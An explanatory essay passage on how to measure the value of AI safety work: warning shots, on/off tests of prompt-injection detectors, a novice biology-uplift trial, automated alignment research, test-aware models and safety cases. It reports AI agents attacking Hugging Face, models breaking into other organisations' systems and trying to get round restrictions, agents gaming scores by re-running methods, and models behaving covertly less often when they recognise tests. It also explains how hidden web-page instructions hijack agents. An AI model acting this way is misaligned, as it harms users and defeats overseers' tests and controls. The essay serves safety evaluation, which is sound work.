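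Their argument is right about one danger, that safety work can make AI look safe enough to attract more money and speed up the building of more powerful systems, much as a levee encourages people to build houses behind it. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how safety work can backfire, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to tell whether a project does more good than harm. That seems right for the field as a whole, but one can often ask whether a particular project mainly limits damage or mainly helps a company build a stronger model sooner.

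### Would people heed a small disaster?

The value of small failures depends on how people respond to them. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing against building superintelligent AI, argues that small AI failures will probably do little good. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them. AI companies can't trace a model's bad behaviour in the same way, the website argues, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

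The website also predicts that people would draw the wrong lesson from a small AI disaster. An AI clumsy enough to cause one would be much weaker than the superintelligence it warns about, so companies could say that the remedy was a smarter AI. Its main precedent is COVID-19. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the pandemic gave governments an excellent reason to ban the riskiest research on viruses, but most of that research continued.

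The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that an accident whose causes people can understand is "a gift". It compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student released to measure the size of the early internet. A coding mistake caused it to disable about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. Five weeks later, the United States announced an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team began with four part-time workers, and comparable teams took well over a decade to spread around the world.

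The early response in 2026 went beyond the shrug that the book's website had described. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35* called the attack "the first warning shot". Members of Congress proposed a bill that would make AI developers report critical incidents and submit to audits, and another that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly. By September, according to *AI #185*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Alexander cautions that it may be too soon to attribute the first two proposals to the attack. Any of these bills could also fail to become law.

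A warning also has to reach the people who could act on it. *AI #185* reports that OpenAI decided not to disclose an incident that came before the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it, and it learned that the attackers were AI agents only because OpenAI came forward.

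## Testing AI systems with and without safeguards

AI developers can compare results with and without a safeguard under the same conditions, whereas the town could not test its old and new sea walls against the same storm. A trained model is a file of numbers, so engineers can copy it, give both copies the same task, and switch a safeguard on for only one.

Holland's problem doesn't disappear entirely, because a model's behaviour usually involves some chance. The same copy may act differently on two runs of the same task, so engineers have to compare averages over many runs. But both copies face the same risk, and protecting one doesn't affect the other. Comparisons between towns or countries rarely meet either condition.

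### The same attacks, with safeguards off and on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on safety tests published with the model, includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read while it works. For example, an attacker might hide text on a web page instructing the agent to send its user's private messages to a stranger. Anthropic's safeguards include small detectors that scan for signs of such instructions.

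Professional testers devised attacks in 129 web environments. Anthropic ran an AI agent in each environment ten times without safeguards and ten times with them, and a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. These rates exclude attacks the agent never encountered.

The table compares this with two other settings. In all three, the model reasoned before it acted.

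| Task | Attempts each way | Attacks that succeeded, off and on | Scenarios with at least one success, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | 1,290 | 31.5% and 0.5% | 81 and 5 of 129 |
| Writing code | 8,000 | 7.03% and 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 2,800 | 7.14% and 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |

The safeguards prevented about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the browser, 70% in coding, and only 28% on the desktop. An attacker with 200 tries at each desktop scenario did about as well with the safeguards on, succeeding in eight scenarios rather than seven, though the additional scenario came from a single success in 200 attempts. Quoting only the browser result would overstate how well the safeguards work.

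In one comparison, the safeguards made no measurable difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, reports that when the model did not reason first, desktop attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without detectors and 0.43% with them. The difference is one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as noise. The model resisted nearly every attack without the detectors, so there were few successful attacks for them to prevent.

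These tests can also expose a safeguard that hardly works. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that its old safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Each figure came from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the first drop could easily be due to chance. If no customer had reported an attack, both sets of safeguards would have looked equally successful.

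A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that a safeguard is worth having, since a safeguard that blocked every web page would reduce the rate to zero. The browser results don't show how often the detectors interrupted harmless work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in good results, and its results are hard to compare with those of its competitors. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one setting, with attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

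### Testing whether the threat is real

In the formula for a non-event, comparing a system with and without safeguards helps to estimate e, the chance that the work stops a disaster that would otherwise come. The comparison reveals little about r, the chance that a disaster was coming, and a safeguard that works in tests would still be useless if none was. Anthropic's testers supplied the attacks themselves, so we can't tell from their results how many criminals would have tried the same thing or how much harm they would have done.

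Researchers can test a threat by leaving a model's safeguards off and seeing whether it helps people do something dangerous. One fear is that AI could teach untrained people to produce harmful viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this risk with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

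Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Without being taught the techniques, they attempted five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

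The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though some improvement is more likely than none. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

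This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent at this work within eight weeks. The safeguards were off, so they can't explain the low success rate. If novices posed little threat at that time, even a perfect safeguard could have prevented only a little harm from them.

The trial can't show how much help later models give. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. They didn't study experts, and their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

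Without such a trial, developers have to decide how cautious to be. Anthropic says it is difficult to be sure whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies safeguards as if the model could. That may be a wise decision given what was known at the time, but a year without an attack would not show whether the model had ever had the ability. Another randomised trial would be much more informative, especially if a third group used the same model with its safeguards on, because researchers could then estimate both the threat and how much the safeguards reduce it.

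### Measuring safety research before and after

Researchers can measure the effect of some safety work by testing a model before and after the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop such training for ten faults, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents used the scores to plan the next one, continuing for up to 48 hours.

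On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(result after − result before) / (1 − result before)

If a model is honest in 60% of tests before training and 90% afterwards, the training method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 81% of the gap on one and 25% on the other would score √(0.81 × 0.25), or 45%. A method would score zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark, so the agents couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest.

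The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly worked in simulated conversations too, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers kept the untrained models for comparison, so any difference must come from the training or from chance. Chance may have helped the winning method, because it was the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly lucky. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had re-run an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The unseen benchmark helps check for this kind of luck.

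The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while people closed 20%. But the agents' figure is the average of the final results from several long searches, while the human figure is the average of six proposals from people who had at most eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

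Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. As Holland observed, the size of an effect depends on the alternative. The full training made a large difference compared with leaving the early version alone, but added only seven percentage points to what Sonnet 5 achieved. The second comparison probably undervalues the full training, because Sonnet 5 was working directly towards this test and covered only ten faults.

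Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that other important parts of alignment research are hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce persuasive work with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly believe they had made a model safe. A good test score can't rule this out if the error is in the test.

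### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Some models can detect when someone is testing them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by the testing organisation Apollo Research with OpenAI, examined covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Across 26 tests, extra training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, the baseline was the version of o3 already on sale. The comparison therefore measured only what the new training added.

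Apollo Research cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests makes these results harder to interpret. As a hypothetical example, suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so 5% of the time when it thinks the task is real. If it recognises 92% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4% (0.05 × 0.08), while the rate in real use will be 5%. If the rate in real use was 13% before training, the training would still have helped, but far less than the tests suggested.

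Anthropic reported concerning hints of this ability in Opus 4.8, along with a growing tendency to reason about how someone would grade its answers. Anthropic thought the effect on the model's behaviour was modest. In September 2026, after its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

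A test can also be too small to catch rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,290 runs has about an 88% chance of missing it. A service that handles ten million runs a day would produce about 1,000 cases in that time.

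Attackers also change their methods. Opus 4.8 resisted nearly every attack in Anthropic's previous browser test, but when Anthropic made the test harder, professional testers found new attacks that succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the newer model reduced this rate to zero across 129 scenarios, though a harder test could reveal weaknesses in it too.

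Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic notes that some of its simulated attackers can practise on the exact scenarios in the test and try each one many times. Criminals usually don't know how their target has set up its system, and repeated attempts make them more likely to get caught.

Even a perfect test of a safeguard would leave out how people might respond if they didn't have it. Without its detectors, Anthropic might have postponed its browser agent, or customers might have watched the agent more closely. A flood simulation has the same weakness if it leaves out the sandbags people might lay.

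### Why nobody can test the industry's history

Engineers can test copies of a model with and without a safeguard, but they can't rerun the last ten years of the AI industry without a particular company, law or research field. They therefore can't measure how much any one of these has contributed to safety overall, even if they can measure the effect of every safeguard it produced.

Suppose a laboratory invents a technique that prevents 100 serious incidents a year once the industry adopts it. If a competitor would have invented the same technique 18 months later, the laboratory can take credit for preventing only 150 incidents. Suppose also that the laboratory's own products led its competitors to release powerful models a year early, causing 200 extra incidents. The laboratory's net effect is then 50 more incidents. Testing AI systems with and without the technique can help to estimate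 how many incidents it prevents each year, but not how soon a competitor would have invented it or how many incidents the early releases caused.

Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because the few leading AI developers read each other's research and hire each other's staff. A company that does little safety research can still benefit from its rivals' work, in much the same way that Italy's utilities benefited from other people's Year 2000 repairs. A model of the industry would need to predict how competitors, investors and governments would have behaved, which is at least as difficult as predicting how people would have behaved without a lockdown.

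A law's effect is uncertain because companies might have adopted the same practices voluntarily, or started following them before the law took effect. With a whole research field, people can disagree even about whether it has helped or harmed safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell, and the revenue can help companies build more powerful models sooner. Better tests of today's models can't show which effect is larger.

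### Judging a safety case before release

Reviewers can still judge whether a company has good reason to release a model. One way is to ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company makes the argument before release, so reviewers can assess its safety work by what it knew at the time, without waiting to see whether the model causes harm.

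*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a safety case whose main claim was that releasing a model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims supported it: that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

This is called an inability argument because it depends on the model being unable to cause the harm. If a model does have the ability, its developer has to argue that controls will contain the model or that it won't use the ability. A developer could cite Hong's trial to argue that a mid-2025 model gives novices little help with laboratory work. For a newer model that might give them more help, the developer would need evidence that the model's safeguards work, such as an on/off comparison.

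Judging how much confidence a safety case deserves is difficult. Barrett and colleagues considered a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all seven do is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% confident in the fragment, reviewers would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. With 50 components, they would need to be about 99.9% confident in each.

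Few claims about a new AI system deserve 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster, whose confidence people can check against how often earlier forecasts were right. AI developers have no comparable record. By the rule of three, they would need about 430 similar claims with no failures to justify that level of confidence from experience alone.

A developer can strengthen the case for a claim by supporting it with several separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But two arguments that rely on the same behavioural tests aren't independent, and both could fail if the model recognises those tests.

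Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the procedure easier for others to repeat, but models that learned from similar text may agree on the same wrong number. The researchers found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, although trying to do so can improve the argument. They recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the argument. Finding a specific flaw is probably more useful than calculating a precise percentage, because it gives the developer something to fix.

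A written argument also makes it easier to learn from failures. If a company had claimed in early 2026 that its audits would reveal any serious misalignment before release, that year's incidents could have refuted the claim. Reviewers could then have checked which of the company's other conclusions depended on the audits. If there had been no incidents, reviewers could still have asked whether the audits were good enough to support the claim.
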